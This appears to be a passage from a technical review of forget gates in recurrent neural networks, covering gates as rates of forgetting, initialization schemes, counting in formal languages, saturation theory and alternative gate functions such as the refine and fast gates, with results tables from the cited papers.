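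In this derivation, a forget gate of 0.9 means that the input is passing at a tenth of its original speed and that the unit should remember for about ten steps. (The exact time constant is 9.5 steps, and the approximation improves as the forget gate approaches 1.) Time runs at full speed when the forget gate is 0 and stands still when it is 1. Giving each unit its own gate lets units run at different speeds and brings the equation close to the update of an LSTM's cell state or a GRU's hidden state.

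Tallec and Ollivier tested the idea on the task of reproducing the previous character of a random sequence, which is trivial without warping. They warped the sequences by repeating characters and compared ordinary, leaky and gated networks with 64 units each. The ordinary networks did much worse than the gated ones once the warping became moderate. Leaky networks solved the task perfectly when every character was repeated the same number of times, but not when the number varied, whereas gated networks solved both versions.

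The leaky networks' success is direct evidence that intermediate gate values can be useful. Their gates are constants. A constant of 1 would make the network an ordinary one and a constant of 0 would freeze the unit, so the constants that solved the task must have been in between. The gated networks' success doesn't show this. In another version of the task, with zeros inserted between the characters, a gate could open at every character and shut at every zero. Tallec and Ollivier don't report the gate values, so the gates could have worked as switches.

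The derivation also covers only part of the usual architectures. It produces forget and input gates that always add up to 1, and it does not justify an output gate or a GRU's reset gate.

### Setting the biases before training

If the gates are rates, anyone who knows roughly how long a network must remember can choose sensible starting values. At the start of training, a gate's value lies around the sigmoid of its bias. For a memory of about $T$ steps, the forget gate should be near $1 - 1/T$ and the input gate near $1/T$. Tallec and Ollivier's chrono initialization therefore sets

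$$b_f = \ln u, \quad u \text{ drawn uniformly from } [1,\, T_{\max}-1], \qquad b_i = -b_f$$

where $T_{\max}$ is the longest time span expected in the data. A unit with $u = 99$, for example, gets a forget bias of 4.6, a forget gate of 0.99 and an input gate of 0.01. Drawing $u$ at random spreads the units over many time scales. The biases are only starting values, because a rare event may require a unit to change its time scale abruptly.

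Practitioners often set the forget bias to 1 or 2. By the same calculation, these biases give gates of 0.73 and 0.88 and memories of about 4 and 8 steps, which is reasonable for many tasks but far too short for some. In Tallec and Ollivier's copy task, the network reads ten characters, waits through 500 or 2,000 uninformative steps, and then reproduces the characters. A forget gate of 0.73 would reduce a stored value by a factor of about $10^{68}$ in 500 steps. In a chrono-initialized network with $T_{\max}$ set to 750, half of the units would initially keep more than a quarter of the value over the same 500 steps.

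The chrono-initialized LSTMs did far better on this task than LSTMs with a forget bias of 1. When the waits varied randomly in length, the two did equally well with a longest wait of 500 steps, but the chrono-initialized LSTMs again did much better at 1,000. They also learned seven times faster on a task that required adding two marked numbers in a sequence of length 750.

Chrono initialization barely helped on ordinary text. Tallec and Ollivier trained an LSTM to predict the next character of Wikipedia articles, and it reached 1.37 bits per character with chrono initialization, using a $T_{\max}$ of only 8, and 1.38 without it. They suggest that short-range dependencies dominate this task. This is consistent with interpreting gate values as rates of forgetting, since gates near 1 help little when prediction depends mostly on recent characters.

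*Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) extends the approach to trained networks and investigates how to adjust them when the time between observations changes. For example, if observations that used to arrive every hour now arrive every half-hour, a forget gate of 0.9 would have to become $\sqrt{0.9}$, or about 0.95, to forget at the same rate per hour.

### A range of time scales for language

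Chrono initialization leaves open how many units should have each time scale. *Multi-timescale Representation Learning* derives an answer for language from the fact that the information one word carries about another falls with the distance $t$ between them roughly as a power law, $t^{-d}$. A power law has a much longer tail than exponential decay, which is the only kind of forgetting a single unit with a constant forget gate can produce. But a sum of many exponential decays can approximate a power law if their time constants follow an inverse gamma distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long.

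The paper tested this by training the same LSTM on the Penn Treebank and on an artificial text with the same word-pair frequencies, in which each word depended only on the word before it. On the Treebank, an inverse gamma distribution fitted the units' time scales best. On the artificial text, the best fit was a narrow peak at half a step, which corresponds to a mean forget gate of about 0.14. Only the data changed, so this is a controlled comparison of the kind missing from the work on saturation. It measures average forget gate values rather than how often the gates saturate, but it indicates that training adapts the rate of forgetting to the text.

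A second experiment used a three-layer network and set the time scales of the first two layers in advance by keeping their forget biases fixed throughout training. In the first layer, half the units had a time constant of 3 steps and half had 4. In the second, the time constants followed the inverse gamma distribution, with 80% below 20 steps and the rest ranging into the thousands. The third layer learned its biases as usual.

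This network predicted text slightly better than the ordinary one. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, was 59.7 on the Penn Treebank instead of 61.4. The gain came mostly from rare words. Perplexity fell from about 2,250 to 2,100 for words that appeared fewer than 100 times in the training text, and hardly changed for the most common words.

Time constants of 3 and 4 steps correspond to forget gates of 0.72 and 0.78, so the whole first layer of the better network was designed with gates centred on soft values. The experiment changed both layers at once, so it doesn't show whether the soft first layer contributed to the improvement, but that layer clearly did no serious harm.

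The researchers switched off second-layer units in groups of 50 to find out what the different time scales were for. Removing units with time constants between 20 and 300 steps did the most damage to predictions of rare words, while removing those with the shortest time constants did the most damage to predictions of the most common words. A unit's average rate of forgetting is thus some evidence of its role, regardless of what its gate does at a particular step.

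### Rates of forgetting and the amount of data

A mixture of time scales also affects how much data a network needs. *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* treats learning across long distances as a problem of detecting a weak signal in noise. During training, an error at one step changes the weights partly because of inputs $\ell$ steps earlier. This influence has to pass back through the gates, so it weakens with distance. If $E(\ell)$ is its total strength over all units, the number of training sequences needed to detect a dependency at distance $\ell$ grows as

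$$N(\ell) \propto E(\ell)^{-\kappa}$$

The exponent $\kappa$ is 2 when the training noise is Gaussian, and larger when very large fluctuations are more common than in Gaussian noise.

Suppose $\kappa = 2$. If all units forget at the same rate and $E$ halves every 10 steps, each additional 10 steps requires four times as much data, and an additional 100 steps requires about a million times as much. If $E$ instead falls as $\ell^{-0.3}$, doubling the distance $\ell$ requires only about one and a half times as much data. A few slow units can produce this power-law decay even if most of the layer forgets quickly.

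A follow-up paper, *Anti-Collapse Dynamics and the Emergence of Multi-Time-Scale Learning* (Livi, 2026), examined how training produces slow units. Its 512-unit networks learned to predict a number that depended on inputs between 8 and 640 steps back. When all units shared one trainable gate, their time scales stayed close together and the influence of past inputs fell exponentially. When each unit had its own gate, the time scales spread widely and the influence fell approximately as a power law, with an exponent of about 0.3.

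In Livi's explanation, the regular part of training pulls long time scales back towards the typical range, while rare, unusually large updates push a few units far beyond it. Such updates weren't enough by themselves in a third network, whose gates stayed frozen at their starting values. Adding large random jumps to the weight updates of its slowest units failed to broaden its time scales in any of ten runs.

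However, the spread of time scales had only a modest effect on the fit to the training data. The network with separate gates reached a loss of about 0.10, and the one with a shared gate reached about 0.12. The theory is about how much data long-range learning requires, so a comparison at one dataset size is a weak test of it.

### Averaging and counting

Two simple tasks make opposite demands on the forget gate. In the first, a unit tracks a slowly changing quantity, such as a temperature, from noisy readings $x_t$. A running average does this:

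$$m_t = f\, m_{t-1} + (1-f)\, x_t$$

An LSTM unit can compute an exponential moving average of noisy readings with a constant forget gate of $f$ and a constant input gate of $1-f$, provided that the candidate content stays in the range where tanh is nearly linear. The cell state copies the latest reading, including its noise, when $f = 0$ and never changes when $f = 1$. The best value lies in between and depends on how fast the true quantity changes.

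If the quantity moves by independent random steps whose typical size is $r$ times that of the noise, the mean squared error is smallest when

$$1 - f = \frac{-r^2 + r\sqrt{r^2+4}}{2}$$

This is the steady state of the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity. The best forget gate is 0.38 when the steps are as large as the noise, 0.90 when they are a tenth as large, and 0.99 when they are a hundredth as large. A gate at 0.38 is soft at every time step, and moving it towards 0 or 1 would make the estimate worse.

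The second task is counting. Suppose that a unit adds 1 to its memory for every symbol it reads. With a forget gate of exactly 1, it holds 100 after 100 symbols. With a smaller forget gate, the earlier additions fade, and after $n$ symbols the unit holds

$$c_n = 1 + f + f^2 + \dots + f^{n-1} = \frac{1-f^n}{1-f}$$

After 100 symbols, this total is 63.4 for $f = 0.99$ and 95.2 for $f = 0.999$. It never exceeds $1/(1-f)$, which is 100 for $f = 0.99$ and 1,000 for $f = 0.999$.

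The shortfall matters when the network has to compare two counts. A standard test is the language $a^n b^n$, strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A natural solution adds 1 for each a, subtracts 1 for each b, and checks that the result is 0. The next table shows the results of this method when the forget gate is below 1. Its last column gives the longest string for which the final value is within 0.5 of 0.

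| Forget gate | Value after 100 a's | b's that bring it back to 0 | Largest $n$ with a final value within 0.5 of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 63.4 | 48.9 | 7 |
| 0.999 | 95.2 | 90.9 | 22 |
| 0.9999 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 70 |

With a forget gate of 0.99, the unit would treat 100 a's and 49 b's as a match. Choosing a target other than 0 can't fix this for all strings, because the final value after $n$ a's and $n$ b's depends on $n$. Counting correctly on strings ten times as long requires a forget gate about a hundred times closer to 1.

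A task that needs a hard forget gate doesn't necessarily need the other gates to be hard. If the input gate is 0.6 whenever an a or a b arrives, the unit counts in steps of 0.6, and equal numbers of a's and b's still cancel because the steps are the same size.

### Networks with infinitely large weights

The requirement for a forget gate of exactly 1 has led researchers to study an idealised network in which gates reach their limits. Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, define the saturated version of a network $M$ with weights $\theta$ as

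$$\text{s-}M_\theta(x) = \lim_{N\to\infty} M_{N\theta}(x)$$

In other words, they multiply all the weights by the same number $N$ and let $N$ grow without bound. In the limit, every positive pre-activation produces a gate of 1 and every negative one a gate of 0. The tanh that computes the candidate content produces only 1 or −1, or 0 when its input is exactly 0.

Merrill and colleagues show how an LSTM of this kind can count. Their unit keeps its old memory at full weight, adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b. It can detect a count of 0 because the hidden state is then also 0. Another b then pushes the input gate's pre-activation below 0, so the gate closes and the count stays at 0.

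A saturated GRU can't count in this way. Its update gate either keeps the old value or replaces it with new content, so the unit never adds to the old value. A fixed number of GRU units can therefore take only a fixed number of states, however long the input. The number of values an LSTM counter can reach grows with the input length $n$, which gives the counter about $\log n$ bits of memory.

The theory fits several experiments with ordinary networks. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021), a survey by one of the theory's developers, reports that trained LSTMs consistently learn languages such as $a^n b^n$, while GRUs don't reliably do so. LSTMs fail on nested brackets of two or more types, which require more than counters. The survey also cites a 2020 study by Shibata and colleagues in which the gates of LSTM language models clustered tightly around discrete values.

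Merrill and colleagues hypothesise that real networks behave similarly to the idealised one, but leave a formal extension to unsaturated networks for future work. Merrill's survey suggests that the similarity may arise because weights tend to grow during training, which would move a network towards its saturated version. The supporting measurements come from transformers, which don't have these gates. The argument also depends on the training schedule, because weights stop growing if the updates shrink quickly enough.

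The saturated limit can be badly misleading for a unit that needs soft gates. The running average with $f = 0.9$ has a forget pre-activation of 2.2 and an input pre-activation of −2.2. Multiplying both by an ever larger factor pushes the forget gate towards 1 and the input gate towards 0, so in the limit the unit never changes. The saturated version is a guide to what an architecture can do with hard gates, but it can't replace measuring the gates of a particular trained network.

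### Whether training finds the exact count

An LSTM that can count in principle may still fail to learn exact counting. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, compared a hand-built LSTM for $a^n b^n$ with trained ones. The hand-built network had three hidden units and handled every string correctly up to $n = 1{,}500$, the longest they tested. The best trained network first failed at $n = 73$. Its training strings went up to $n = 21$ and its validation strings up to $n = 71$, so it generalised only slightly past the longest validation string. Lan and colleagues also cite an earlier LSTM, trained by Weiss and colleagues, that began to fail at $n = 256$.

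*Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022) found that none of its trained LSTMs recognised any of the very long sequences. Longer training continued to reduce the loss, but more and more slowly, and didn't solve the problem. However, models with lower validation loss tended to count correctly over longer distances.

That relationship is loose, however. *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (2018) trained several LSTMs on a related language with three symbols, using strings with $n$ up to 50. The runs ended with similar losses but generalised to different lengths. The counting table suggests how this can happen. Forget gates of 0.999 and 0.9999 both work up to $n = 20$, so short strings hardly distinguish them, but 0.999 fails soon afterwards, while 0.9999 works up to about $n = 70$.

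Lan and colleagues argue that the usual training objective is at fault. They varied the weights of the hand-built network in random directions and calculated the loss at each point. The correct network was not at an optimum under cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting the next symbol, so a worse network could score better. This remained true when they added L1 or L2, two common penalties on large weights. The result is empirical and covers one language and one hand-built solution, and they don't offer it as a proof for LSTMs in general.

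Longer strings were increasingly rare in the set-up, which helps to explain this. A string with $n$ of at least 73 would turn up about five times in a trillion draws, so failing on such strings adds almost nothing to the expected loss. Penalties on large weights can also contribute, because a forget gate of 0.9999 needs a pre-activation of about 9.2.

The correct network did become an optimum under a different objective, minimum description length, which is the number of bits needed to write down the network's weights plus the number needed to encode the data using the network. Simple weights take few bits even when they are large, while a small weight with many decimal places takes many. The measure changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) used an evolutionary search instead and found small networks that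 count exactly. Those networks had free-form structures and weren't LSTMs, so they don't establish that a similar search would find the exact solution in an LSTM.

### When forgetting keeps a computation correct

Any forgetting causes errors in a counter, but Kavuncu and Hafez (2026), in *LSTM-UT*, found a task in which forgetting prevents errors. They studied looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly, so the recurrence runs over depth rather than sequence positions. They trained these networks to run Rule 30, which repeatedly updates a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours. The rule is chaotic, so a single wrong cell eventually leaves about half the row wrong.

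Each pass through the block had to perform one update. The networks were trained on 1 to 12 updates and tested on whether they stayed correct for 60. The plain looped transformer carried its whole state forward at every pass, which is equivalent to a forget gate of 1. In five training runs, it became unreliable after 18 to 31 updates. A version with an LSTM-style memory cell, including a forget gate, still had 99.7% of rows completely correct after 60 updates.

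To find the cause, Kavuncu and Hafez multiplied the plain network's carried state by 0.9 at each pass before adding the block's output. This was the only change, and it required no extra weights. All five runs then reached 60 updates, with 99.6% of rows completely correct. A factor of 0.5 also worked. With a factor of 0.9, a small error introduced into the state halved in about 6 passes, close to the half-life of 6.6 that the formula gives, compared with about 39 passes in the plain network.

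The decay doesn't erase the row because the block writes the updated row back into the state at every pass. Another of their networks kept only about 14% of its carried state per pass and was still correct after 60 passes. A half-life describes how long a stored number lasts if nothing renews it, and information can last much longer when the network keeps rewriting it. A row of 0s and 1s suits this because the block can restore each cell to a clear 0 or 1, so small errors fade. A count held in a single memory cell can't be corrected this way, because nothing marks a value such as 63.4 as an error.

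Removing the forget gate from the LSTM-style version made errors in the memory cell grow instead of fade, and only two of five runs reached 60 updates. The cell's average size also rose to between 31 and 40, compared with at most 2.4 with the forget gate. Gers and colleagues had added a forget gate to the LSTM because of the same kind of accumulation.

Kavuncu and Hafez conclude that decay was sufficient in the plain network, but they do not claim that it is always necessary or always sufficient. When they combined a fixed decay of 0.9 with a learned gate on the block's output, only two of five runs reached 60. They tried only two fixed decay factors, so it is unknown how close to 1 the factor could be.

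A second task asked the networks to run up to 20 updates and then reproduce an earlier row. A fixed decay didn't help, because it fades everything in the state at the same rate, and recall requires keeping some contents longer than others. The plain network and the version with a decay of 0.9 both recalled 54% of the requested rows exactly, while the version with a decay of 0.5 recalled 45%. The two networks whose gates responded to the input, without an added fixed decay, recalled about 70% and 68%.

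## Why training leaves gates short of 0 and 1

A unit that has to keep half of a stored value for 100 steps needs a forget gate of $0.5^{1/100}$, or about 0.9931, which the sigmoid reaches at a pre-activation of about 5. In an ordinary LSTM, forget gates start with pre-activations near 0 or 1, so training has to move them most of the way to 5. According to Gu and colleagues, this often fails because the gates start too close to the middle of their range and because the sigmoid's gradient shrinks as a gate approaches 0 or 1.

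### A start near the middle

With small random weights and a bias of 0, all forget gates start near 0.5. Gu and colleagues measure a unit's memory by its decay period, $1/(1-f)$, which is close to the time constant for long memories. A gate at 0.5 has a decay period of 2 steps. The usual bias of 1 gives a gate of 0.731 and a decay period of only about 3.7 steps.

A short memory at the start of training also makes a longer one hard to learn, because the same gates weaken the error signal. Over 100 steps, a gate at 0.731 reduces the signal to about $2 \times 10^{-14}$ of its original strength, so it has almost no effect on whether the network learns to keep the information.

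### A slope that shrinks towards both ends

The second reason comes from the sigmoid's slope. If $f = \sigma(a)$, the gradient that reaches the pre-activation is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\, f(1-f)$$

where $L$ is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The factor $f(1-f)$ is 0.25 at a gate value of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.0099 at 0.99. Gu and colleagues conclude that past some threshold "learning effectively stops". They add that better starting biases can't fully solve this, because the gradient still has to pass through the sigmoid.

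*Towards Non-saturating Recurrent Units for Modelling Long-term Dependencies* (Chandar, Sankar and colleagues, 2019) describes the same difficulty as a trade-off. A gate has to saturate to carry gradients over many time steps, but once saturated it hardly receives any updates itself.

The sigmoid's shallow slope near 0 and 1 could explain why few gates get from 0.9 to 0.99, but not why Li and colleagues found so many between 0.1 and 0.9. The slope is largest at 0.5, so it can't hold a gate there. Ordinary sigmoid gates can also move past 0.1 and 0.9. In Karpathy and colleagues' networks, every gate started near 0.5, and those in the upper layers still became nearly binary.

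### A one-dimensional test

Ohno and colleagues treat the slope argument as a hypothesis and test it on the simplest problem that contains it. A single unit starts with a stored value of 1, takes in nothing new, and should still hold $\lambda$ after $k$ steps. Its forget gate is constant, so the only quantity to learn is the pre-activation $a$, and the loss is

$$L(a) = \left|\sigma(a)^k - \lambda\right|$$

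Training moves $a$ downhill on this loss. In the limit of very small training steps, with $\tau$ for training time, $da/d\tau = -\partial L/\partial a$. The gate value then changes at the rate

$$\frac{df}{d\tau} = -\sigma'(a)^2\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}$$

The slope is squared because it reduces both the gradient that reaches $a$ and the effect of any change in $a$ on the gate. A gate at 0.99 therefore moves about 640 times more slowly than a gate at 0.5 that receives the same gradient.

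As long as the gate is below its target, the equation becomes

$$\frac{df}{d\tau} = k f^{k+1}(1-f)^2$$

With a target of 1, the solution satisfies $1-f \approx 1/(k\tau)$ late in training. Ohno and colleagues prove that the distance to 1 shrinks in proportion to 1/time, so training ten times as long cuts it to a tenth.

Measured by memory, this is much better than a standstill, because the decay period $1/(1-f)$ grows in proportion to training time.

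The same equation indicates how much each of Gu and colleagues' two reasons matters. The gradient on the pre-activation has size $k f^k (1-f)$, which the table gives for $k = 100$.

| Forget gate | Slope $f(1-f)$ | Left after 100 steps | Gradient on the pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | $8 \times 10^{-31}$ | $4 \times 10^{-29}$ |
| 0.731 | 0.20 | $2 \times 10^{-14}$ | $7 \times 10^{-13}$ |
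| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.00003 | 0.0003 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The gradient is strongest at a gate value of about 0.99, even though the sigmoid's slope is small there, and almost zero at 0.5, where the slope is largest. In this problem, with a memory of 100 steps, the gate's starting value therefore hinders learning far more than saturation does. Ohno and colleagues see the same two stages in their learning curves for $k = 10$. Every gate function they try learns slowly for roughly the first 40 iterations because the stored value fades, and saturation becomes the main limit only afterwards.

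A real network has a better chance of learning long dependencies than the table suggests, because its gates vary from step to step and shorter dependencies can start to lengthen the memory. Most of these experiments also used Adam or RMSprop, which enlarge the steps for weights whose gradients are consistently small. This should partly offset the shrinking slope.

### Why a function that flattens sooner learns faster

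Ohno and colleagues prove that a gate function that flattens more gradually than the sigmoid learns extreme values more slowly, so a small slope can't be the only difficulty.

They compare gate functions by their order of saturation, which is how quickly the output approaches 1 as the pre-activation grows. A function $\phi$ has a higher order than $\psi$ if, for every positive constant $m$,

$$\lim_{a\to\infty} \frac{1-\phi(a)}{1-\psi(m a)} = 0$$

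(A technical condition, which typical functions meet, also requires $\psi^{-1}(\phi(a))$ to be convex for large $a$.) Because of the constant $m$, stretching the input alone doesn't give a function a higher order. Their theorem shows that when the two functions' slopes are compared at the same output, the ratio of the higher-order function's slope to the other's grows without limit as that output approaches 1.

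The theorem seems paradoxical only if one compares slopes at the same pre-activation. Ohno and colleagues' proposal, the fast gate, applies a hyperbolic sine before the sigmoid:

$$\phi(a) = \sigma(\sinh a), \qquad \sinh a = \frac{e^a - e^{-a}}{2}$$

At a pre-activation of 3, the fast gate's slope is about a hundredth of the sigmoid's, but its output is already 0.99996, while the sigmoid's is 0.95. With the fast gate, a unit that needs an output of 0.99 can therefore reach it at a pre-activation below 3. The next table compares the functions at equal outputs and includes a version of softsign, which approaches its limits very gradually.

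| Gate value | Sigmoid: pre-activation | Sigmoid: slope | Fast gate: pre-activation | Fast gate: slope | Softsign: pre-activation | Softsign: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 1.5 | 0.22 | 8 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 2.2 | 0.047 | 98 | 0.0001 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.0010 | 2.6 | 0.0070 | 998 | 0.000001 |

The softsign gate reaches 0.99 only at a pre-activation of 98, where its slope is a hundredth of the sigmoid's slope at the same gate value. The fast gate's slope at 0.99 is 4.7 times the sigmoid's. Training moves a gate value at a speed proportional to the square of the slope, so the fast gate's value moves about 22 times as fast as the sigmoid's.

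In the one-dimensional problem, the softsign gate's distance to 1 shrinks only as $\tau^{-1/3}$, where $\tau$ is training time, so a tenfold longer memory takes a thousand times as much training. The sigmoid gate's distance shrinks as $1/\tau$, and the fast gate improves on that by a factor of the squared logarithm of $\tau$, which is a modest gain. The fast gate also learned fastest when Ohno and colleagues repeated the experiment with RMSprop and Adam. Saturation does slow learning, but every smooth function that stays between 0 and 1 must flatten somewhere, so the remedy is to reach the flat region sooner.

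### Small slopes as protection

Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, give a different reason why long memories are hard to learn, which they call the curse of memory. The same recurrent weight acts at every step, so the longer a unit's memory, the more past uses of that weight affect its state. A tiny change to the weight can then change the state a great deal, even if gradients neither vanish nor explode.

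They analyse a linear unit, $h_{t+1} = \lambda h_t + x_{t+1}$, with a fixed $\lambda$ that plays the part of a constant forget gate. For independent inputs with a variance of 1, their formula gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{dh_t}{d\lambda}\right)^2\right] = \frac{1+\lambda^2}{(1-\lambda^2)^3}$$

The typical (root-mean-square) sensitivity is therefore about 16 at $\lambda = 0.9$ and about 500 at $\lambda = 0.99$. A training step that suits the first unit would be much too large for the second.

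Zucchet and Orvieto propose scaling down the input as $\lambda$ grows and learning $\lambda$ through a function, such as the sigmoid, that changes it in smaller and smaller steps near 1. If $\lambda = \sigma(a)$ and the input is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}$, the typical sensitivity to $a$ is 0.64 for $\lambda = 0.9$, 0.70 for 0.99 and 0.71 for 0.999. The sigmoid's shrinking slope, which Gu and colleagues consider a defect, almost exactly cancels the growing sensitivity to $\lambda$. Zucchet and Orvieto therefore list LSTMs among the architectures that already reduce the problem.

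The cancellation holds in this form only when $\lambda$ is fixed and the inputs are independent, but real gates change with the input. Still, a steeper gate function near 1 isn't automatically better, and the best slope depends on how sensitive the rest of the network is.

### Changing the starting values and changing the gate

Gu and colleagues' two remedies correspond to their two reasons, so testing them separately also tests the explanation. The first remedy, uniform gate initialization, spreads the starting gate values evenly between 0 and 1:

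$$b_f = \sigma^{-1}(u), \qquad u \text{ drawn uniformly from } \left[\tfrac{1}{d},\, 1-\tfrac{1}{d}\right]$$

where $d$ is the number of units. Half the units start with a decay period above 2 steps, about one in ten with more than 10, and at most one in a hundred with more than 100. Chrono initialization puts far more units at the long end and needs an estimate of the longest dependency, which uniform initialization does without.

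The second remedy, the refine gate, leaves the starting values alone and changes how the network computes the gate. A second sigmoid gate $r$ adjusts the original gate $f$, and the result $g$ multiplies the memory in place of $f$:

$$g = r\left(1-(1-f)^2\right) + (1-r)f^2$$

When $f = 0.9$, the effective gate $g$ ranges from 0.81 when $r$ is 0 to 0.99 when $r$ is 1. The original gate sets a decay period of roughly 10 steps, which the refine gate can adjust to between about 5 and 100. Neither sigmoid has to produce the 0.99 alone, and $r$ can still change $g$ when $f$ is stuck. When $g$ reaches 0.99 this way, its slope with respect to the original pre-activation is 0.018, nearly twice that of a plain sigmoid at the same value. By Ohno and colleagues' definition, the refined gate still has the same order of saturation as a plain sigmoid, and its distance to 1 still shrinks as 1/(training time).

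The table shows how LSTMs performed with each change. The copy task had 500 blank steps, as in one of Tallec and Ollivier's experiments. In the image tasks, the network read a picture one pixel at a time and then classified it. The pixels of the digit images were read in a scrambled order.

| Forget gate | Copy task | Scrambled digits, accuracy | Colour images, accuracy | WikiText-103, perplexity |
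|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, bias 1 | no progress | 94.77% | 63.24% | 35.8 |
| Uniform initialization | slow progress | 96.05% | 67.63% | 34.9 |
| Refine gate | performed poorly | 95.84% | 71.85% | not reported |
| Both | solved | 96.43% | 71.05% | 34.6 |

The copy results are consistent with the calculation for the one-dimensional problem. When $r$ is 0.5, the refine gate leaves $f$ unchanged, so an LSTM with only the refine gate added starts with the same short memory as the standard LSTM, and almost no gradient crosses the 500 blanks. Uniform initialization gives a 256-unit layer a few gates as high as 0.996. Such a gate still holds about 14% of a value after 500 steps, which is enough for training to begin.

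Two other methods solved the copy task without a refine gate. One was chrono initialization, and the other used ordered gates, whose values rise from 0 to 1 across the layer by construction. All the successful methods gave the network some long memories from the start.

On WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles, uniform initialization accounted for 0.9 of the total improvement of 1.2. On the colour images, the refine gate made the larger difference, although some runs with it and some with the standard LSTM diverged. In a reinforcement learning test, an agent had to recall a colour after a distracting task, in episodes of up to 600 steps. The combination was the only LSTM variant to come near the best possible score on both versions of the recall task.

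### What the gates looked like afterwards

Gu and colleagues plotted the forget gates before and after training on the copy task. The standard LSTM never developed gates close enough to 1. With uniform initialization alone, the distribution hardly changed, which they attribute to saturation. With the refine gate added, the gates started from the same distribution but reached extreme values during training, which Gu and colleagues call "nearly binary activations".

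That phrase needs some care, because each histogram contains one average per unit, taken over all steps and sequences. An average near 0 or 1 means that the gate stayed near that value almost all the time, while a gate that switched back and forth would have an average in between. The histograms show that some units held their memory almost permanently, as the copy task requires, but they contain no evidence of switching.

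Networks with chrono initialization also solved the task, and their gates started at extreme values and barely moved. A network can therefore succeed at copying without learning its typical forget-gate values. This result supports the argument about starting values more than the argument about slopes.

A reverse experiment tests the effect of the slope more directly. Gu and colleagues started the forget gates at about 0.9975 (a pre-activation of 6) and trained the networks to add two marked numbers in a sequence of length 500. The networks started with long memory, so any difficulty had to come from something else. The standard LSTM was stuck after 10,000 iterations, while the version with the refine gate solved the task. After training, the refine-gate version's shortest decay period was less than a tenth of the standard LSTM's. Sigmoid gates can evidently get stuck near 1, at least when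 they start there.

*ReGLA* (2025) later added the refine gate to gated linear attention, a linear recurrent model, and gave the same argument about the sigmoid's vanishing slope.

### The fast gate in full networks

Ohno and colleagues replaced the forget gate's sigmoid in full LSTMs with other functions, starting every version at the same gate value, 0.731. On an adding task with sequences of length 5,000 and a copy task with 500 blanks, the fast gate learned faster than the other gate functions. The softsign gate failed completely. This failure is the most informative result for the theory, because softsign flattens slowly and should have succeeded if slow flattening were enough.

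Results on more realistic data are less dramatic. In the next table, rare words are those that occur fewer than 100 times in the training text, and each speech clip is a raw recording of 16,000 samples.

| Forget gate | Scrambled digits, accuracy | Colour images, accuracy | Penn Treebank, perplexity | Rare words, perplexity | Raw speech, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 95.71% | 69.14% | 60.22 | 2,027 | 21.5% |
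| Refine gate | 95.93% | 69.55% | 60.50 | 1,936 | 83.9% |
| Fast gate | 96.18% | 70.06% | 60.09 | 1,976 | 92.3% |

The choice of gate matters little on images and text. On colour images, scores differ by about one percentage point, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.5 across three runs. When the networks had 128 units instead of 512, those with sigmoid, refine and fast gates all scored between 62% and 63% on colour images.

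The comparison also makes Gu and colleagues' results look less decisive. Their standard LSTM scored 63.24% on the colour images, about 8 points below the version with both changes. With the same number of units, Ohno and colleagues' LSTM scored 69.14% with the ordinary sigmoid and 70.29% with both changes, a gap of just over 1 point. The set-ups differ. For example, Ohno and colleagues tied the input gate to the forget gate in all these LSTMs, while Gu and colleagues' standard LSTM kept the two gates separate. Even so, much of the original gap may have come from an unstable baseline.

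The exception is raw speech, where training with the sigmoid diverged within a few epochs and training with the refine gate diverged before reaching its full accuracy, but the fast gate trained stably. Based on Zucchet and Orvieto's account, we would expect a steeper function near 1 to cause more trouble, so their account can't be the whole explanation here.

Ohno and colleagues also tracked time constants during the adding task. With the fast gate, the time constants grew into the thousands of steps, far beyond those of the other gate functions. Chrono-initialized sigmoid gates started with time constants of up to 5,000 steps, which didn't change. These figures only estimate each gate's typical setting, because they come from its bias alone and leave out the current input and hidden state, which also affect the gate.

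Ohno and colleagues also applied the hyperbolic sine twice. The resulting gate sped up learning on the synthetic tasks even more but brought almost no improvement on images. They suggest that image tasks require complex features besides long time scales.

### Units without bounded gates

A different proposal has a confusingly similar name. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Refined Gate*, describe "gate undertraining", in which gates saturate early and stay nearly constant while the rest of the network continues to learn. Their refined gate combines the sigmoid's output with the unit's input:

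$$g_t = \sigma(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b) + x_t \quad\text{or}\quad g_t = \sigma(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b) \odot x_t$$

The result can be negative or greater than 1, so it isn't a gate in the usual sense. Cheng and colleagues apply it to the LSTM's input and output gates but not to the forget gate, where repeatedly multiplying by values above 1 would make the gradients explode.

In one test, LSTMs with four hidden units were trained to add two binary numbers digit by digit. The plain LSTM failed to converge on 100-digit numbers, while a version with the additive change on its input gate converged in 12 epochs. The sigmoid part of that gate changed visibly wherever the sum carried a digit, while the plain LSTM's input gate stayed almost flat. On the word-level Penn Treebank, changing both gates lowered perplexity from 82.1 to 79.5.

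However, these results don't confirm the slope argument. Cheng and colleagues' derivation shows that adding $x_t$ leaves the gradient on the gate's pre-activation unchanged, including the factor $f(1-f)$. The addition also gives the input a direct route past the sigmoid, which may account for the improvement.

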